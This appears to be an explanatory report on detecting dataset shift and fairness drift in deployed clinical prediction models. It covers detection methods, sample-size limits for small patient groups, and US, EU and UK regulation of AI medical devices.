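An update can cause problems even if it makes a model more accurate. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, imagines a doctor whose model gives one diagnosis for a patient and, after an update, a different diagnosis for a second patient with the same symptoms and history. The doctor can't tell whether the new answer is a correction or a mistake. Hatherley calls this update opacity, meaning that experts cannot explain why two versions of a model respond differently to the same case.

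Doctors learn from experience when to trust a model, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites work by Bansal and colleagues (2019) in which updates sharply reduced how well people and AI systems performed together. Performance recovered as users adapted, but in a hospital, patients could come to harm before doctors adjusted.

One objection is that this holds AI to a double standard, since colleagues also change their minds and clinical guidelines are revised. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about the change, that small changes in training data can greatly alter a model's output, and that a model can affect far more decisions than one doctor. This reply works better for colleagues than for guidelines, which also affect many patients, but guidelines usually come with published reasons that a doctor can look up.

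Developers could explain the differences between model versions or issue a short summary with each update. Hatherley doubts that either would be enough, because explanations of complex models are only approximate, and a summary of overall changes may not help with a particular patient. Developers could also favour updates with a high compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right.

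Suppose the old model was right about 800 of 900 patients in a large group and 80 of 100 in a small one. If the new model is still right about 790 of those 800 and 60 of those 80, its compatibility score is 97% overall but only 75% in the small group. Doctors who mainly treat the small group would find the update much more disruptive than the overall score suggests.

Hospitals can also end up with different versions of a model if each retrains it on its own patients. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that local retraining could help minorities under-represented in the original data, but could also leave some hospitals with a much worse model. Training one shared version on data from every hospital would prevent these differences, but that version might fit the largest group best and serve others poorly.

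Changes between versions also complicate consent. Doctors don't usually have to tell patients which software informed their advice. But when an adaptive system helps deliver a treatment, such as robotic surgery, Hatherley and Sparrow argue that standard information about the system may not be enough. The risks of a patient's second operation could differ from those of the first, and the manufacturer may be unable to say what they are.

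## What monitoring can detect and what regulators require

Monitoring means checking a deployed model repeatedly so that staff can tell whether it still works. Without these checks, a hospital may keep a model that has failed or, if it retrains on a fixed schedule, replace one that still works. The problems that monitoring can detect depend on which data have arrived. Patients' features are available immediately and their outcomes days or months later, but collecting enough outcomes to compare small groups can take years.

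### Comparing inputs without waiting for outcomes

The fastest method compares the features of recent patients with those of earlier ones. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that does this in four steps.

1. It divides the records into batches, such as one for each month.
2. For each batch, it calculates the distribution of a feature, or of two or three dimensions that summarise many features.
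3. It measures the distance between every pair of batches.
4. It plots each batch as a point, with similar batches close together, so that an abrupt change appears as a jump.

The distance comes from the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the distributions in two months and *M* is their average, then

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ D(*P*, *M*) + ½ D(*Q*, *M*),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The distance is the square root of JSD. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If doctors order a troponin test for 50% of patients in one month and 70% in the next, the distance is 0.17.

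That distance measures how much the input data have changed, not whether the model now makes more mistakes. The change is harmless if the model gives the correct risk for both tested and untested patients. It is worse when the model becomes inaccurate but the distance stays at zero. For example, if a new treatment halves the risk of death among patients with the same features, the model's predictions will be twice what they should be. Comparing inputs alone cannot detect this kind of concept shift.

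### The study of seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested label-free monitoring on the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards between 2010 and August 2020. They trained a neural network on data up to 2018 to predict death in hospital within two weeks from 91 inputs, such as laboratory tests and imaging reports.

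Their detector compares the network's predictions, instead of its inputs, for recent patients and a reference sample, and tests whether the difference could easily have arisen by chance. The team chose this design after trying several others on artificial shifts, such as added noise. They then applied it to real changes, both by comparing whole groups or periods and by checking each day the patients from the previous 14 days.

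| Change | Did the detector find a shift? |
|---|---|
| Patients' sex | No |
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and more for younger patients |
| Admission from a nursing home or another acute care hospital | Yes |
| Model from community hospitals used at academic ones | Yes |
| Model from academic hospitals used at community ones | No |
| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No |
| Change in the number of D-dimer or BNP blood tests at one hospital | Yes |
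| COVID-19, whole period | No |
| COVID-19, 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

The COVID-19 results show that the length of the comparison period matters. A shift that lasted a few weeks disappeared when the team pooled many months of data. The troponin result is harder to interpret, because either the new test was harmless for this model or the detector missed its effect.

The shifts affected some patients much more than others. The AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases after the changes in D-dimer and BNP testing, and by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases after the BNP change. The team also checked performance by age and sex, but not by race or income.

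Subasri and colleagues found that retraining when the detector flagged a shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. They report that this raised the AUC by 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic. An improvement is plausible, but one this large is hard to believe. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, barely better than chance, yet its AUC in the main diagnostic groups was between 0.75 and 0.87.

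The main article doesn't report a false-alarm rate or detection delay, the two figures a hospital most needs when choosing a detector. The settings allow a rough estimate of false alarms. The best version acted when a daily test gave a *p*-value below 0.01, so in a year with no change, about three or four of the 365 tests would trigger it by chance. These false alarms would tend to cluster, because consecutive 14-day windows share most of their patients.

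*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* reached a similarly favourable conclusion, also in a simulation, using retinal photographs from 44,135 patients. It recommends testing the method on historical shifts in a real product before relying on it.

### Tracking calibration once outcomes arrive

Once outcomes are known, a hospital can compare them with a model's predictions. Suppose it admits 2,000 patients in a month and the model predicts an average 5% risk of death within 30 days, or 100 deaths. The hospital can count the actual deaths 30 days after the last admission. If the model is well calibrated, the count will fall between about 81 and 119 in 95% of months, so a count of 80 is a reason to investigate.

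The same error takes longer to detect in a small group. If the group makes up a tenth of admissions and has the same average risk, the model predicts 10 deaths and 8 occur, which is within the range of 4 to 16 expected from chance alone. The shortfall would have to continue for about nine months before the group's total fell outside the expected range.

Totals can also hide errors that cancel out. If the model predicts 20 deaths too many in one group and 20 too few in another, the predicted total will still match the actual total. Within a group, predictions may be accurate on average but wrong at the risks that determine treatment. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, measured this in synthetic patient data. The average difference between predicted and observed risk was about 7 percentage points, but in the worst band of predicted risk it averaged 34 points. Some of that larger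 difference is probably due to chance, since a band may contain few patients from a small group.

Hospitals that can't wait for outcomes may monitor substitutes. *TRIAGE* recommends tracking the distribution of predicted risks and the model's confidence, and regularly testing the model on newly collected patient data. It also warns that stable averages can hide drift in vulnerable groups.

### Cumulative-sum alarms on group gaps

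To monitor fairness drift, a hospital has to choose a performance measure and track how much it differs between groups. Roy and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on how clinicians use the score. They would compare sensitivity for sepsis alerts and readmission scores, where the main harm is a missed case. For predicted risk of death, they would compare calibration, because doctors use the score in conversations about the goals of care, where the number itself matters.

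A gap measured in a single period is noisy. KAISEN therefore uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until they are large enough to act on. If *S* is the gap in the current batch of patients, *μ* its average during a normal period and *κ* a small allowance for noise, then

new total = max(0, old total + *S* − *μ* − *κ*).

An alarm goes off when the total reaches a set level. For example, say the normal gap is 20 percentage points, the allowance is 0.5 and the alarm level is 31. If the gap widens to 30 points and stays there, each batch adds 9.5 to the total, which reaches 38 at the fourth batch and sets off the alarm. If the gap is 30 points for only one batch, then falls to 15 and stays there, the total drops from 9.5 to 4 and then to 0, with no alarm.

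Roy and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in 48 runs, using three simulated populations for each of 16 diseases. They compared patients who had Medicaid or no insurance with commercially insured patients, in batches of 1,200. After 20 batches in each run, they gradually lowered the scores of correctly flagged patients in the Medicaid and uninsured group. They measured the gap between the groups as the larger of the differences in sensitivity and false positive rate, and set the alarm level at four, six or eight times the gap's normal standard deviation.

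| Alarm level | Shifts detected, of 48 | Average delay | False alarms | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.46 batches (about 1,800 patients) | 59 | 10 batches |
| 6 | 40 | 2.50 batches (3,000 patients) | 27 | 21 batches |
| 8 | 38 | 2.87 batches (about 3,400 patients) | 11 | 52 batches |

With a stricter alarm level, the monitor gave four-fifths fewer false alarms but missed three more shifts, and the delay roughly doubled. The delays exclude shifts the monitor never detected, so strict levels look faster than they are. At the middle level, a hospital with 2,000 admissions a month would wait about six weeks for a true alarm and get a false one about every 13 months. If it monitored 16 independent gaps, it would get a false alarm every three or four weeks.

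The errors depended much more on the simulated population than on the disease. At the middle level, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three populations, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. This second population had the noisiest gap during the normal period, so the method set its alarm level higher, which made a real change harder to detect. An alarm level that works at one hospital may therefore work badly at another.

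These results come from software-generated patients and a shift that the researchers designed, so they are weak evidence of how often a hospital would miss a real one. The test was also easier than most real cases because the disadvantaged group made up about 30% of patients, the outcome occurred in 17% to 38% of them, and every outcome was known.

### Why small groups can take years

The number of patients needed to compare two groups' sensitivity follows from a standard formula. If the true sensitivities are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of patients with the outcome in each group is

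*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. To tell 80% from 70%,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 = 290.

Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have the outcome. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 admissions a month, a group makes up 10% of them, and 5% of patients have the outcome. The group then has 200 admissions and 10 outcomes a month, so the hospital needs 29 months to reach 290 outcomes in that group. The remaining patients reach 290 in just over three months.

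The hospital can shorten the wait by using all the outcomes in the larger group. Because that group has nine times as many patients, the hospital needs only about 180 outcomes from the smaller group if the smaller group has the lower sensitivity. Collecting them takes 18 months. The larger group's outcomes don't help the hospital detect whether sensitivity within the smaller group has fallen from 80% to 70% since launch. That comparison uses only the smaller group's patients and requires 290 outcomes from each of the two periods being compared.

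Smaller gaps take far longer to detect. Telling 80% from 75% requires about 1,090 outcomes per group, or nine years at this hospital if both groups have equal numbers. Batches in the KAISEN test contained roughly 60 to 140 patients with the outcome in the disadvantaged group. This hospital would need 6 to 14 months to collect that many, so a delay of 2.5 batches would last between 15 months and three years.

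A finding of no significant gap is therefore hard to interpret without the number of patients. Roy and colleagues rearrange the formula to calculate the smallest gap that each comparison could reliably detect. In their five-way comparison by race, the smallest group had an average of nine patients with the outcome, so the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of 60 percentage points or more. The gap by age was 11 points and not significant for any disease, but the test could reliably detect only gaps above 33 points. They recommend printing the smallest detectable gap next to every result. They also estimate that detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power takes roughly 8,000 patients per group, although their table gives 73% power at that size.

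### Pooling hospitals, missing race data and intersecting groups

By pooling their data, ten hospitals like the one in the example would collect 290 outcomes in about three months. But pooling can hide a problem that exists at only one of them. If sensitivity for the group is 70% at one hospital and 80% at the other nine, the pooled figure is 79%. Hospitals may also set different thresholds or code the same outcome differently. The dashi software can measure how much each hospital's data differ from the others', which helps identify hospitals whose data need further checks before pooling.

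Missing race data lengthen the wait and can also bias the result. If staff fail to record race for a fifth of the group, the hospital gets 8 usable outcomes a month and waits 36 months. Suppose the model catches 64 of 80 cases among patients whose race is on record and 8 of 20 among those whose race is missing. The hospital would measure a sensitivity of 80% when the true figure is 72%, and waiting longer would not correct the error. Race may be missing more often for patients who arrive too ill to answer questions or who need an interpreter, and the model may also work less well for them.

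Patients also belong to several groups at once. If a tenth of the example group has no insurance, that subgroup has one outcome a month, and collecting 290 would take 24 years. In the KAISEN data, the combination of race and insurance had the largest gap, averaging 70 points, but its smallest group averaged only three patients with the outcome. The smallest gap the comparison could reliably detect was 102 points, more than the maximum possible gap of 100. Roy and colleagues had not planned significance tests for combinations and do not treat these gaps as findings. A hospital could combine some small groups to get a result sooner, but this might average away the difference it was looking for.

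### What each method misses

| Method | What it can miss | What can cause a needless alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing inputs | A changed risk for patients with the same features | A harmless change in the mix of patients |
| Comparing predictions | The same, and changes that leave the spread of predictions alone | A real rise in illness that the model predicts correctly |
| Tracking calibration | Errors that cancel out, and harm to small groups | Treatment that prevents predicted events |
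| Cumulative sums on group gaps | Gaps in small or unrecorded groups | Chance, or a change in the mix of patients within a group |

None of these methods can detect an error in the label itself, such as the care-management algorithm's use of cost or a diagnosis that doctors miss more often in women, because monitoring compares predictions with the same flawed records.

Monitoring can also mislead when a model has altered the outcomes used to evaluate it. It can flag a model because its alerts prevent the predicted events, and miss a harmful model whose AUC has risen. A hospital can interpret these changes in measured performance only if it also records what staff did after each prediction.

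An alarm does not identify its cause either. KAISEN includes a diagnostic meant to distinguish gaps caused by the model's use of misleading inputs from gaps caused by bad labels. It identified the cause correctly in all 144 simulated cases when the researchers specified which inputs to examine. When they specified unrelated inputs, it identified the cause correctly in none of 48 cases and reported no material gap in 36 of them. In another 48 cases with both causes, it could identify only one.

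Corrections made after an alarm also need to be checked. In the same data, setting separate thresholds for each insurance group narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 runs, from an average of 51 points to 22. Recalibrating each group separately improved calibration on average but widened the gap in 28 runs and narrowed it in 19. A hospital that saw only the calibration results might conclude that it had made the model fairer even when the gap in error rates had widened.

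### US rules for AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only some of the AI that hospitals use, because it treats only a subset of health care applications as medical devices (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). It has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices.

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to a device. Since 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the original application and later make the planned changes without another. Under FDA guidance, the plan has three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A plan could, for example, allow yearly retraining as long as sensitivity stays above a minimum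 in every patient group. However, if the retraining labels are contaminated, the new version could pass that test and still be worse than the old one.

Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) are voluntary, and *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that most manufacturers do not use them. Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who conducted the study, call this a missed opportunity to improve devices.

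The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life is still a draft. The January 2025 version recommends that manufacturers report performance in relevant subgroups and describe how they will monitor the device. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Guidance on pulse oximeters, which can read too high in people with dark skin, is on the second-tier list. Even final guidance is only a recommendation, so a manufacturer can meet the law in another way.

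Section 522 of the same act lets the agency order a manufacturer to collect data on a marketed device. Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, reports that the FDA describes this authority as limited and says it lacks the resources to use it much more widely. The FDA has also asked the public how to evaluate AI devices in real use. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* lists the topics, including performance metrics, data sources and the events that should trigger a response.

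On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a patient-safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a group of US hospitals will supply more than 12 months of data, and that ECRI will publish evaluation reports and interactive dashboards. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027. If data collection starts only after recruitment ends, the first full year of data will end in about March 2028.

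This project could ease the sample-size problem, since it will combine data from many hospitals. It can find fairness drift only if the hospitals supply outcomes and patients' group membership, and ECRI publishes results by group. ECRI will also be an outside auditor of the products it monitors. According to the study of retinal images, shift detection may be harder for an outside auditor than for a manufacturer, because it requires technical knowledge of each product.

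### The US rule on discrimination by decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include formulas and flowcharts as well as AI. The duty falls on hospitals, doctors and insurers, not on software companies.

The regulation, at 45 CFR 92.210, requires the organisations it covers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Both duties took effect on 1 May 2025. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity, but the ruling did not concern decision tools.

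The identification duty is meant to make hospitals find inputs like the race multiplier in the old kidney equation. The care-management algorithm is a harder case because it did not use race. A hospital looking for racial inputs would have passed it, although its use of age and sex would have brought it within the duty. The general ban on discrimination applies whatever the inputs are, but the regulation does not require a hospital to measure a tool's accuracy by group. A hospital could therefore list its tools, reduce the obvious risks and still not know that one of them misses more cases in Black patients.

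Another federal rule gives hospitals information they could use for such a check. Since January 2025, companies that sell certified record software have had to let users see details of the predictive models they supply, including any available information on how the developer tested them for fairness. This requirement could end under a proposed federal rule known as HTI-5, which would remove more than half of the certification criteria, including requirements on clinical decision support, according to ECRI's *AI resources*.

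### European and British rules

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an independent conformity assessment before sale. Several of its articles are directly relevant to drift and inequity.

- **Article 10** requires developers to examine training and test data for possible biases. Under strict conditions, it allows them to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias.
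- **Article 13** requires the instructions for use to state, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups.
- **Article 15** requires developers of systems that keep learning after launch to reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations".
- **Article 72** requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime.

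Article 15 is the only rule described here that addresses feedback loops by name, and it covers only systems that continue to learn. A fixed model can also change the outcomes it predicts, and those outcomes can contaminate the labels of another company's model. The general monitoring duty in Article 72 might lead a provider to notice this, but only if hospitals share what they did with the predictions.

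The Act set these duties to begin on 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as 2 August 2028. Under either date, the duties did not yet bind device manufacturers in December 2026. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices out of the part of the Act where the high-risk requirements apply directly.

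Until then, manufacturers in the EU must follow the Medical Device Regulation, which requires them to monitor their products after sale. The regulation covers software but has no specific provisions on dataset shift or feedback loops.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also regulates medical AI through device law. Since 16 June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had to run a surveillance system for each device, report serious incidents and look for trends. In 2023 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published joint principles on pre-approved change plans. The plans should be limited in scope, based on risk and evidence, and transparent to users. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, which uses selected products to work through regulatory problems. In September 2025 it launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

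The table shows which of these rules deal with results by patient group.

| Rule | Status | Results by patient group |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | Voluntary | Only if the plan includes them |
| FDA life-cycle guidance | Draft, not binding | Recommended |
| US non-discrimination rule | Duties on tools since May 2025 | No duty to measure them |
| EU AI Act, medical devices | From August 2027, or up to a year later if the delay is adopted | In the instructions, "when appropriate" |
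| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | No specific duty |
| Surveillance rules in Great Britain | In force since June 2025 | No specific duty |

None of these rules sets a general duty to keep publishing results by patient group after launch, which detecting fairness drift would require.

### What hospitals do

More US hospitals test their predictive models for accuracy than for bias. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals said they used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to run these tests, so patients at poorer hospitals may be less likely to benefit from monitoring.

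These are the hospitals' own reports, and a single test for bias is a much lower standard than tracking a gap over time. Hospitals that rely on staff complaints will miss some faults, because nurses can easily notice too many alerts, as they did with the Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan, but a missed case produces no alert.

HIT Consultant wrote in August 2026 that US health care had no central, standard way to track wrong recommendations from algorithms or how often they reached patients. To help address this, ECRI had just expanded its network for reporting device problems to include AI, and by November it had begun to receive reports.

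Detecting a fault also helps only if someone can act on it. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive Marcus Schabacker advises hospitals to decide before launch who has the authority to withdraw a device. He also doubts that a nominal human review offers much protection. A hospital that requires a clinician to look at every X-ray still does not know how often a quick look catches a serious error, so it has to audit the reviewers too.

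### The case for lighter and for stricter duties

Device manufacturers argue that existing law is sufficient. AdvaMed, their US trade group, told the FDA that current quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for checking designs and monitoring products after sale, according to MedTech Dive. It warned that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* lists mechanisms including collecting feedback, handling complaints and controlling faulty products.

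Coleman proposes that the FDA concentrate on devices whose output gives objective grounds for concern, instead of monitoring every device. The false-alarm rates in the KAISEN test lend this some support, since a hospital that monitored every gap in every model would spend much of its time on false alarms. Models also differ in how fast they drift, and a tool that measures an organ on a scan may need less attention than one that decides who gets treatment. ATA Action, a telemedicine group, favours pre-approved change plans in its comments on generative AI (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

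Complaints are a weak way to detect a gap between groups, because nobody at the bedside can see one. In the example hospital, if a group has 10 outcomes a month, a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% means one more missed case each month. Each miss looks like an ordinary error, and no clinician sees enough of them to notice a pattern. Targeted surveillance has the same problem, because the objective grounds for concern may not appear until someone has compared the groups.

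Supporters of stricter duties also point out that devices reach the market with little evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices cleared by December 2025 to registered prospective trials. Most of the studies were observational, with limited analysis of subgroups. Monitoring after launch will therefore often be the first serious test of a device in the patients it affects. The lack of a linked trial does not show that a device is harmful, and a trial with death as its outcome would make little sense for many imaging tools.

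The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, takes a position between the two. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the association asks for monitoring in proportion to risk, from occasional retesting to continuous surveillance, and suggests that the FDA consider making manufacturers responsible for it. It also points out that the FDA's reporting tool has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and proposes new fields for a model's stability and for differences between training data and current patients.

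A separate problem is that no manufacturer can pool the results of models that hospitals build for themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argues that Congress should create a framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. The framework would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices.

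The sample-size problem is a strong argument for making manufacturers and shared registries mainly responsible for monitoring. If the law made each hospital test every model in every group, most of the results would be too uncertain to act on, and small hospitals would be least able to afford the testing. A manufacturer with ten customers like the example hospital could find a 10-point gap in about three months if the hospitals sent it patients' outcomes and group membership. Hospitals would still have to look for problems specific to their own wards, and regulators would have to check separately whether the label measures what patients need.
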